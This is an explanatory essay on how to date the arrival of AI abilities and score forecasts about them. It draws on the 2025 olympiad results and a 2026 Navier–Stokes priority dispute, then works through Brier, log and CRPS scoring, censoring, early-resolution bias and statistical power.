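The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two days and a maximum score of 42. Contestants sat the 2025 exam on 15 and 16 July, and a gold medal required 35 points. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 by solving five of the six problems. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced the same result for an advanced version of its Gemini model. Both companies said their systems had worked within the human time limit, in ordinary language and without tools.

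OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs and published the proofs so that anyone could check them. The olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs. DeepMind said it had delayed its announcement because the organisers had asked AI companies to let the students celebrate first. OpenAI replied that it had waited until after the closing ceremony.

OpenAI was first to announce, and DeepMind was first to have an official grade. Neither fact shows which system reached gold level first. The two-day gap between the announcements reflects how the companies handled grading and publicity, and it is trivial for an ability that may have been present for months. New olympiad problems appear once a year, so a system that reached gold level in February would have had to wait until July to prove it on problems that could not have been in its training data.

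The last comparable failure came a year earlier, in July 2024, when DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold. People had translated the problems into Lean for them, and the systems had spent up to three days on some problems. DeepMind's systems therefore gained the ability between July 2024 and July 2025.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, had been on general release since June 2025. MathArena, a site that tests models on new competition problems, gave it only 13 of the 42 points. A few days later, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the same model could solve five of the six problems. They had it write a solution, then repeatedly look for errors and correct them until the solution passed its own checks. In their first version they also suggested trying induction on one problem and coordinates on another, but the model still solved five in later runs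 without these hints. If this scaffold counts as part of the system, a product that anybody could buy was capable of gold before either company's announcement.

The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano avoided these problems because it depended only on whether some AI would win gold by the end of 2025. The result of a bet on which company would be first would have depended on the rule used to decide it, so a tie is the most sensible verdict.

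### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

In September 2026 a dispute over priority broke out about a much harder problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force such as gravity. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

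*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official description, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, every flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever if no force acts on it. A covers infinite space, and B covers space that repeats periodically. Under statements C and D, which cover the same two kinds of space, some smooth start combined with some smooth force leads to a breakdown. A and C could both be true, because C allows a force and A does not.

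On 8 September OpenAI published a proof of C and D. In its example the fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without the force. The proof solved the problem as Fefferman wrote it, but left open whether a fluid can blow up without a force. Most experts leave out the force when they state the problem, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, so some of them might say that OpenAI used a loophole.

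The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a private capacity, had published a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had spent about a year on the project with Claude and OpenAI's models, and Tao (2026) notes that their arguments contain significant AI input. On 20 November they published the result most experts had in mind, a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the AI use in that work as heavy too.

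| Result | Who found it | When they had it | When they announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with several AI models | 15 August 2026 | 7 September |
| Euler, no force | Nearly 100 OpenAI agents | Early September | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | 5 September | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, no force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI | By 20 November | 20 November |

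Each row has a fairly clear winner. OpenAI itself accepts that the pair were first on the forced Euler problem. The dispute is about how independent OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. They then set a new model, in training since 28 August, to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, separate groups of agents received statements A and B and statements C and D. When one group unexpectedly solved the unforced Euler problem, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them had started, and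 another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean.

Buckmaster found OpenAI's choice of approach suspicious because, he wrote, almost nobody else was trying to use a smooth force, and OpenAI began only after hearing about his work. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. By his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he asked whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that it did not look up user data, but it did not answer the question about training. He added that he was not accusing anyone of anything.

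Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". He said the model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, although Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Those two months cover only part of a year's work, but they include the breakthrough of 15 August, which would have been the most valuable part to copy.

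The shared method also has an innocent explanation. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it in published work, and by 2023 they had used it to make a version of the Euler equations blow up with a rough force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the remaining step was to make the force smooth, and that both teams relied heavily on the pair's work. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they didn't need anyone's private drafts to find the method. The earlier work also left the AI with less to solve than the age of the problem suggests.

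The rumour may have mattered even if no data leaked. It suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind, which is very useful to know when deciding whether to spend millions of dollars trying. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where news that a bug exists can be enough for someone else's agents to find it. He estimates that the whole effort's 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. About 130 billion of those tokens went on Navier–Stokes, or roughly $6.5 million. When an ability costs this much to use, a model can easily have it for some time before anyone pays to test for it.

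For this model the interval is very short, because its training started only eight days before the proof. For AI in general there is no good early limit. OpenAI describes the new model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra but does not report having 10,000 Astra agents attempt the same problem. Without such an attempt, nobody can tell how much of the success came from the new model and how much from the number of agents.

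Such disputes may also make future dates harder to establish. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that if everyone behaved as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish. The gap between having a result and announcing it would then grow.

### How two forecasting questions would resolve

In 2020, the Metaculus user isinlor asked, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved by then. If the question is taken at face value, the answer became yes on 8 September 2026, because OpenAI's agents had proved two of the statements that the official description accepts.

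A judge who refused to count the forced version of Navier–Stokes would have to wait until 20 November, when two mathematicians using AI released a proof of the unforced version. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. He had chosen the approach, and Claude had supplied key steps. These cases are harder to judge, because the judge must decide how much human direction a proof can involve and still count as solved "by AI".

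Within hours, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Masullo had shared it with colleagues months before but hadn't finished writing it. If the draft is correct, and if "solved" can mean privately having the essential argument, a person may have solved the next problem before any AI did. That reading is strained, and a rule that counts only complete, public proofs would exclude it.

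Leaving the decision to the Clay Mathematics Institute would not help much. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance, so the "next" proof might be whichever one a journal prints first. The institute can also include people in an award for their earlier insights, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might share a prize for a proof that AI wrote. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim a prize.

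The other question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal, so OpenAI's release on its own website doesn't count. If a journal later accepts the proof, the natural reading is that the question resolves to the journal's publication date, which would depend on the speed of referees as well as the progress of AI.

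Even then, someone could object that the system was not operating independently. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the staff to a bumble bee carrying information between groups of agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the proof the output of mathematicians and AI models working together. But OpenAI says the information came from the agents' own intermediate results. If so, people chose what to pass on but contributed none of the mathematics, and "independently" is defensible. Outsiders can't repeat the run to see how much the steering mattered, because they have no access to the model.

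A market on Manifold, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, has a better rule for this. People may design, train and prompt the system, but they may not add new mathematical insights, and the AI must produce the complete argument. A judge then at least knows what to look for in the prompts. The market's rules on evidence are less careful, because they allow either a peer-reviewed paper or an official submission to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which does not take submissions.

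A forecaster who had expected AI to produce a valid solution in September 2026 would therefore have been right about what happened and right on the "next" question as worded, but the question about independence would still be unresolved.

### A procedure

Question writers can't remove every difficulty of this kind, but they can keep records that make most disputes smaller.

1. Define the system as closely as in the rewritten text-reversal forecast, and also limit the money or computing that a team may spend. Ten thousand agents and one chatbot are different systems even when the model is the same.

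2. Record the last tested failure of each system, with the date, the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. A hundred failures out of a hundred bring that down to about 3%.

3. Record the first tested success, using the date when the system produced it. Keep the announcement date separately, along with any earlier date that a company gives for an unreleased model, since outsiders often can't check these.

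4. Retest older models with the best current elicitation. If one passes, move the latest possible onset back to the date when that model existed. The answers must still be out of the model's reach, so anyone retesting GPT-6 Astra on Navier–Stokes would have to cut it off from everything published since September 2026. It's best to do this early, because developers withdraw old models.

5. Name one system as first only if its first success came before the other system's last fair failure. In every other case, call a tie and score the forecasts accordingly. The olympiad is a tie by this rule, because nobody recorded a fair failure by either company's system after the other had succeeded. On the forced Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI has the first known success, but a rival laboratory with an equally strong unreleased model and no recorded attempt could not be ruled out.

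## How to score the predictions

Once a judge has ruled on what happened, the obvious way to score the forecasts is to count how many came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

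These figures can't show whether the authors forecast well, because they don't include probabilities. A 48% success rate is almost exactly right if the authors gave each prediction a 50% chance, but it means they were badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. The rate also depends on how bold the predictions were. The authors prefer to predict unlikely events, since predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing".

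Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked readers for probabilities so that those who were wrong could see whether they had been confidently wrong or only guessing. For half of the questions, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that on a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the answer. The ranges therefore showed overconfidence about two years before the question was due to resolve.

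### Rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can't raise their expected score by misstating their beliefs. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of someone who believes the probabilities Q but states P. If higher scores are better, the rule is proper when S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if P = Q, so any misstatement lowers the expected score.

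Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%, and someone who says so scores 0.72 on average. Someone who says 5% averages 0.80, because they score 0.95 whenever the die doesn't land on six, which happens five times out of six. A forecast of 0% would average even more.

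For a yes/no question, the Brier score is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability of yes, and x is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes q but states p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is zero when p = q, so the best strategy is to state q.

The log score is ln p if the answer is yes and ln(1 − p) if it is no. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is q expects a score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This rises with p while p is below q and falls once p is above it, so the forecaster again does best by reporting q.

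Counting hits is also a scoring rule, if a hit means that the outcome the forecaster rated most likely happened. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who thinks an outcome has a 51% chance gets the same score by reporting 99%, so hunches and near-certain forecasts can't be told apart by their scores.

### Where the Brier and log scores differ

The two scores treat confident mistakes very differently, as the scores for an ability that does appear show:

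| Probability the forecaster gave | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

If a model does show the ability, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores only slightly worse than one who gave it 1% under the Brier score, but much worse under the log score. A forecast of 0% gets a log score of minus infinity.

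Whether the Brier score or the log score is better depends on what people will use the forecasts for. A precaution that costs a hundredth as much as the harm it prevents is worth taking whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. Gneiting and Raftery describe how any proper score for yes/no questions can be written as an average over such thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold c the same weight, while the log score weights it by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Low thresholds matter to someone worried about rare but dangerous abilities. Metaculus says it uses log scores partly because it is interested in unlikely events with large consequences.

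Under the log score, one careless forecast of 0% can ruin a long record, even if the real fault lay in an ambiguous question. Metaculus therefore restricts yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. With limits like these, the log score is the better default for forecasts of abilities, partly because it works well even when nobody can date an ability's onset exactly.

### Which system will be first

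A question about which system will be first needs an option for each plausible system and one for "none by the deadline". The probabilities must add up to 100%. The Brier score becomes

Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all the options, and xᵢ is 1 for the option that came true and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0 to 2. (Treating a yes/no question as one with two options gives twice the score from the shorter formula, so anyone comparing Brier scores should check which version they have.) The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the option that came true.

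Suppose that forecaster 1 gives systems A, B and C chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, and gives "none" 20%. Forecaster 2 has no idea and gives each option 25%. If B is first, their Brier scores are

Forecaster 1: 0.5² + (0.2 − 1)² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.94

Forecaster 2: 0.25² + (0.25 − 1)² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.75

Forecaster 2 wins. But suppose the judge can't establish whether A or B was first, calls a tie and averages the scores for the two outcomes:

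| Ruling | Brier, forecaster 1 | Brier, forecaster 2 | Log, forecaster 1 | Log, forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.34 | 0.75 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| B first | 0.94 | 0.75 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| Tie, scores averaged | 0.64 | 0.75 | −1.15 | −1.39 |

Forecaster 1 now wins under both scores. A ruling about two companies' test records reversed the two forecasters' ranking, although neither forecaster had any influence on the ruling.

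When B wins outright, forecaster 1's Brier score is worse mainly because forecaster 1 put 50% on A, since the two forecasters gave B similar chances. The log score doesn't depend on how a forecaster divided the remaining probability among the losing options.

The question has to state the rule for ties from the start, because the rule affects what an honest forecaster should say. Under averaging, the best forecast for A is its chance of winning outright plus half its chance of a two-way tie. If a tie only means that nobody knows which was first, as with the 2025 olympiad, a better score is the logarithm of the total probability given to A and B. Forecaster 1 then scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 and forecaster 2 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. This score rewards honesty as long as the judge would be just as likely to be left unsure if A had been first as if B had.

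Forecasters can also predict the system and the date together by giving a probability to each combination, such as "B, in the first half of 2028". Medical statisticians face the same problem when a patient could die of any of several causes. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (Guan, 2021) gives a log score for this setting. This score remains strictly proper when some events haven't happened yet, as long as the reason the data are missing is unrelated to the outcome.

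### Dates

A forecaster who predicts a date should spread probability over many possible dates. Let F(t) be the probability they give to the ability appearing by time t, and let T be the true onset. The standard score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

The term 1{t ≥ T} is 0 before the onset and 1 from then on. At each t, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will the ability appear by t?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. The CRPS is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite average date, and lower scores are better.

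The CRPS is in units of time. If a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over 2027 and the ability appears at the end of March, the CRPS is 1.75 months. A forecaster who had named only the end of June would score 3 months, because the CRPS for a single date is the size of the error.

The log score for an exact date is ln f(T), where T is the date the ability appears and f is the forecast's probability per unit of time. It gives no credit for probability placed close to T but not on it. For example, two forecasters might each put 5% on the month in which the ability appears, with the first putting the remaining 95% on the next month and the second putting it on a month ten years later. They get the same log score, but the first forecaster's CRPS is less than a month and the second's is about nine years.

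Researchers have disagreed about whether a forecast should get credit for a near miss. According to Gneiting and Raftery, José Bernardo argued that only the probability placed close to the true value matters when judging a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists wanted scores that account for how far the forecast was from the outcome. The atmospheric scientists have the better case when AI forecasts are used for planning, because preparations for an ability expected in March are still useful if it appears in April.

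The CRPS can become infinite if an ability may never appear. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the ability never appears, and it does appear. The Brier score for every later deadline is then at least 0.09, so the total grows without limit. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, solve this by stopping the integral at a fixed date. The score then covers only the forecast up to that date, and forecasters still get the best expected score by giving their honest probabilities for that period.

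The choice of cutoff date can decide who wins. In a simulation by Taggart and colleagues, a well-informed forecaster who consistently predicted events too late beat a less informed but unbiased one when the cutoff was 6 months, but lost when it was 12 months. The organisers of a forecasting contest should therefore fix the cutoff before they see any results.

### Onsets that nobody can date exactly

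When testers have only narrowed an onset to the interval between the last fair failure, at time a, and the first success, at time b, the log score uses the probability that the forecaster placed on that interval:

ln [F(b) − F(a)]

If there was no earlier test, this becomes ln F(b). If no system has succeeded by today, it becomes ln [1 − F(today)], the logarithm of the probability placed on "later than today", including "never".

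For example, DeepMind's systems reached gold level at some point between the 2024 and 2025 olympiads. A forecaster who had put 30% on that period would score ln 0.3 = −1.20, and one who had put 10% on it would score ln 0.1 = −2.30. Their scores don't depend on whether they favoured February over June, since nobody knows in which month the systems reached that level.

This formula also gives a provisional score for abilities that no system has yet. If one forecaster gave an ability a 60% chance of appearing by now and another gave it 20%, and it hasn't appeared, they score ln 0.4 = −0.92 and ln 0.8 = −0.22. The final score will replace this one, and it can't be higher, because

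ln [F(b) − F(a)] = ln [1 − F(a)] + ln [(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))]

The first term on the right is the score for correctly expecting nothing by time a. The second term uses the probability that the event falls in the interval, given that nothing had happened by time a, and is never above 0.

Scores also depend on how often people run tests, because less frequent testing leaves wider intervals between tests, and a wider interval contains more of the forecast's probability. We can still compare two forecasters who answered the same question, but an average score of −0.5 on abilities tested once a year doesn't necessarily mean better forecasting than −1.5 on abilities tested every month.

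The timing of the tests can cause a more serious problem. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) warns that if missing dates are related to the onset, the forecast with the best expected score may not be the true one. This is plausible with AI, because people tend to run a test when they suspect it will succeed, as OpenAI did with the Millennium problems. The remedy is a fixed timetable, such as a test on the first day of every quarter. The possible intervals are then non-overlapping outcomes, and the log score is strictly proper for the probabilities placed on them.

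If a retest of an older model moves the interval, anyone who has kept the forecasters' full distributions can recalculate the scores.

### Why early answers favour people who expected fast progress

A question like "Will an AI do this by 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day before the deadline, but as no only when the deadline arrives. If people score only the questions that have resolved so far, they will mostly be scoring questions that resolved as yes.

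Suppose a hundred such questions, written at the start of 2026, are about abilities that each have a 50% chance of appearing by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the five years. After one year, about ten questions have resolved, all as yes. On those ten, a forecaster who correctly said 50% every time has a Brier score of 0.25, and one who said 90% every time has 0.01. The second forecaster continues to look much better until the end of 2030, when the remaining questions resolve as no. With about half of the hundred resolved as yes, the first forecaster still has 0.25, but the second has 0.41.

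Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. When Lehmann checked the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, events appeared to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. Lehmann also examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus, 35 of which had resolved early and still had deadlines in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of yes answers, for a given forecast, by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect would be much larger in a set made up mostly of long-range questions about AI.

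The same simulation by Taggart and colleagues shows how the bias can put the wrong forecaster first. They generated failure dates for 10,000 products and compared five forecasters. One used the best information correctly, while another had the same information but predicted failures too soon. When they scored only the roughly 21% of products that had failed within four months, the forecaster who predicted too soon came first. The best forecaster came first when they scored every product and computed the CRPS only up to six months.

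The bias with yes/no questions is easy to avoid. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of scoring. Their paper is about AI forecasters, but the rule works just as well for people. They give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040.

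Someone who predicted rapid progress may object that this ignores their best results until 2030. The objection is reasonable, because an ability that appears early does count against a person who thought that nearly impossible. But it has to be scored together with all the abilities that haven't appeared yet. If forecasters gave a probability for each year, every question can be scored as of today. If someone said only "70% by 2030", nobody knows how much of that probability they meant for the first year. Assuming a constant yearly risk over five years would give about 21%, but that would be unfair to a forecaster who expected progress to accelerate.

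Early resolution can also tempt people to misstate their beliefs. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who care more about a score they will receive soon than about one they will receive later. Suppose an event can happen early or late, and an early score is worth 1 + r times as much to the forecaster as a late one. If they believe the event has probability q overall and probability e of happening early, they minimise their expected Brier score by stating

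(q + er) / (1 + er)

This is higher than q unless q is 1 or e or r is zero. With q = 50%, e = 20% and r = 0.5, the best answer is about 55%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in the forecasts of 202 Metaculus users. When events that could happen at any time before a deadline happened 70% of the time, forecasts averaged about 79%. The users were much better calibrated on events with a fixed date, such as elections. The difference remained after Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for topic and compared each person only with themselves. A general tendency to expect change could produce the same pattern. Hoga and Lehmann argue against that explanation by noting that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions asking whether an event would fail to happen.

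They prefer to replace "When will it happen?" with "Will it have happened by 1 January?" and to withhold all rewards until that day. Metaculus also guards against gaming by averaging each score over the whole period the question was scheduled to be open, counting any time after an early resolution as zero. Otherwise a forecaster could predict nearly 100% at first, when the question could only resolve yes, and lower the prediction near the deadline. Even with this rule, the reward for an early yes still arrives sooner, which matters to an impatient forecaster.

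### Predictions that depend on scale

Some forecasters are willing to predict what a model of a given size will do, but not when anyone will build it. They can make a conditional prediction, such as "If a developer trains a model with 10^28 operations by the end of 2028, it will pass this test (70%)". If nobody trains such a model by then, the prediction is void and isn't scored. Metaculus treats its conditional questions the same way.

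Voiding a prediction when the model is never built keeps the score proper, because the forecaster then gets nothing whatever probability they stated. Their probability affects their score only if the model is built, so they should state how likely it is to pass in that case. This may differ from how likely it would be to pass if someone trained it regardless. Developers are more likely to pay for a huge model when smaller ones look promising, so the models that get built may be the ones most likely to pass.

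A void prediction also gives no credit to a forecaster who rightly doubted that anyone would build the model. The organisers can ask separately whether the model will be built. Without that question, a forecaster could make twenty predictions about enormous models and never be scored on any of them.

A better approach is to ask for the probability that the ability will first appear in each range of scale, such as below 10^26 operations or between 10^26 and 10^27. The formulas for dates then work with scale in place of time. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-3's three-digit addition first appeared between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the log score would use the probability a forecaster had placed on that range. If the largest model fails, the score uses the probability placed on "larger than anything built so far". The question should also specify a family of models, since the scale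 at which an ability appears varies between designs.

### Scores relative to a baseline

A Brier score of 0.1 might be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. To allow for this, forecasters compare it with the score of a baseline forecast on the same questions. Weather forecasters use the skill score, which for the Brier score is

1 − (forecaster's average score) / (baseline's average score)

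A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. Forecaster 2, who gave every option 25%, can serve as the baseline in the example with systems A, B and C. Forecaster 1's skill is then −0.25 if B is first and 0.15 if A and B tie.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score. With the Brier skill score, what forecasters can gain by misstating their beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the baseline's score avoids the problem altogether, because forecasters can't change the amount subtracted.

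Metaculus' Baseline score uses log scores to compare a forecast with a fixed baseline. On a yes/no question the baseline is 50%, which earns 0, and a perfect forecast earns 100. Someone who says 80% gets 68 if they are right and −132 if they are wrong. This baseline can be far too easy to beat. On the 2024 Codeforces question, anyone who agreed with the crowd's 1% earned about 99 points. A forecast that extrapolates from past test scores is usually harder to beat.

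Metaculus also calculates a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. The scores on each question add up to zero. On the Codeforces question, most people would get about 0, which more fairly reflects what they showed. But a Peer score depends on who else took part, so the same forecasts will score higher against beginners than against experts.

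The person who chooses the scoring method can also influence the ranking. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that when the AI Futures Project ran a survey of forecasts for 2025, the staff member who judged the outcomes and chose the method promised to stay anonymous on the leaderboard. Anonymity reduces the temptation to favour oneself, but publishing the full method before anyone submits a forecast reduces it more.

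Under a proper score, honest forecasts give the best result on average, but a contestant may care more about coming first. Paleka and colleagues point out that when many questions depend on one uncertain fact, a contestant can guess that fact and base every forecast on the guess. Nearly all questions about AI abilities depend in this way on how fast the field moves. Suppose there is a 50% chance of fast progress, in which case twenty abilities will all appear, and otherwise none will. A forecaster who honestly says 50% each time will get a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 90% each time will get either 0.01 or 0.81, which is worse on average but beats every honest forecaster half the time.

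## How to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one

One good overall score is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster can top a leaderboard by gambling on fast progress. Asking more questions helps, but with AI abilities, additional questions soon add little.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose two people have forecast the same questions. For each question, subtract one person's Brier score from the other's. Let d be the true average of these differences and s their standard deviation. The average over n independent questions then has a standard error of s/√n. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. Both conditions hold if d is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first plus 0.84 for the second), which gives

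n ≈ 7.84 (s/d)²

If d = 0.05 and s = 0.25, the comparison needs 196 questions. If d is half as large, it needs 784.

A difference of 0.05 is fairly large. If every ability on a list has a 70% chance of appearing, a forecaster who knows this and always says 70% does better than one who has no idea and always says 50%, but by only 0.04 per question on average. Here s is about 0.18, so it takes 165 questions to tell them apart reliably. If the second forecaster says 60%, it takes about 660. The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year, so even 165 would take more than sixteen years.

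Forecasting tournaments, which mostly cover politics and economics, have produced similar numbers. A participant in one large tournament estimates in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, published by Telling the Future, that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck. In late 2024, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored the best forecasting bot over 122 questions, but Metaculus, which ran the contest, found that the lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

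### When one cause moves every answer

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Questions about AI abilities aren't, because nearly all of them depend on the overall pace of progress. If the correlation between any two answers is ρ, and one forecaster is more optimistic than the other by the same amount throughout, n questions carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

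independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten questions are worth about 2.7. A hundred are worth about 3.3, and adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but even with ρ = 0.1 the limit is 10. If each year supplies the equivalent of 3.3 independent questions, collecting 165 takes fifty years.

The algebra of the Brier score shows where the problem comes from. If two people state probabilities a and b, and x is 1 when the ability appears and 0 when it doesn't, the difference between their scores is

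(a − x)² − (b − x)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)x

When one forecaster gives a higher probability than another on every question, each ability that appears improves the first forecaster's score relative to the second's. Suppose 16 of 20 abilities appear in a fast year and 4 in a slow one. A bullish forecaster who says 80% each time has a Brier score of 0.16 in the fast year, against 0.32 for a cautious one who says 40%. In the slow year, the bullish forecaster scores 0.52 and the cautious one 0.20. Neither has distinguished one ability from another. Guessing the pace correctly is valuable, but each year provides only one test of that guess.

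The pace of progress cancels out of the comparison if each forecaster is the more optimistic one on half of the questions, by similar amounts, because a fast year then helps both equally. By the same algebra, n questions are then as informative as n/(1 − ρ) independent ones. Ten questions count as about 14, so the correlation helps. Questions about which of two abilities will come first have much of the same effect, because a general speed-up moves both dates.

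Question writers can also pair easy tasks with hard ones of the same kind, such as emptying a familiar dishwasher and emptying one in an unfamiliar kitchen. A forecaster who is simply optimistic will raise both probabilities, but one who understands robots should know how far apart to put them, and can show this whether progress that year is fast or slow.

If the questions already exist, you can still compare forecasters who gave the same average probability. In the fast year above, another person might also have averaged 80% by giving 90% to the 16 abilities that appeared and 40% to the four that didn't. This person's Brier score would be 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the one who said 80% every time. Both expected the same number of abilities to appear, so the difference in scores comes from knowing which ones would.

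None of these methods tests whether a person can predict the pace of progress, because that test takes several years. Paleka and colleagues recommend using separate periods with new forecasts for each, since forecasts made on one day for three later years all depend on the same guess. Even separate years may not be enough for AI. If progress is faster than expected three years in a row, a person who always predicts faster progress than everyone else will win all three. A year of slower progress than expected is the most informative for judging such a person.

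### The best of many

Suppose 421 people with no skill enter a contest. About 21 of them will, by luck, pass a test that an unskilled person has a 5% chance of passing. If interviewed afterwards, some of those 21 will probably give persuasive accounts of how they did it.

One correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of entrants, which lowers it to about 0.01%. With d = 0.05 and s = 0.25, this raises the number of questions needed from 196 to more than 500. An easier approach is to test the 21 winners again on a new set of questions. About one of them should pass by luck.

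ForecastBench is a contest in which people and AI systems forecast world events. It had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, so a few might well have beaten the market prices by luck. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) corrected for the number of tests and found no forecaster who beat the market prices.

On AI questions, lucky forecasters tend to succeed together. Far more than 21 bullish entrants may pass in a year of fast AI progress, and hardly any in a slow year. The second set of questions won't eliminate the lucky ones if it covers another fast year.

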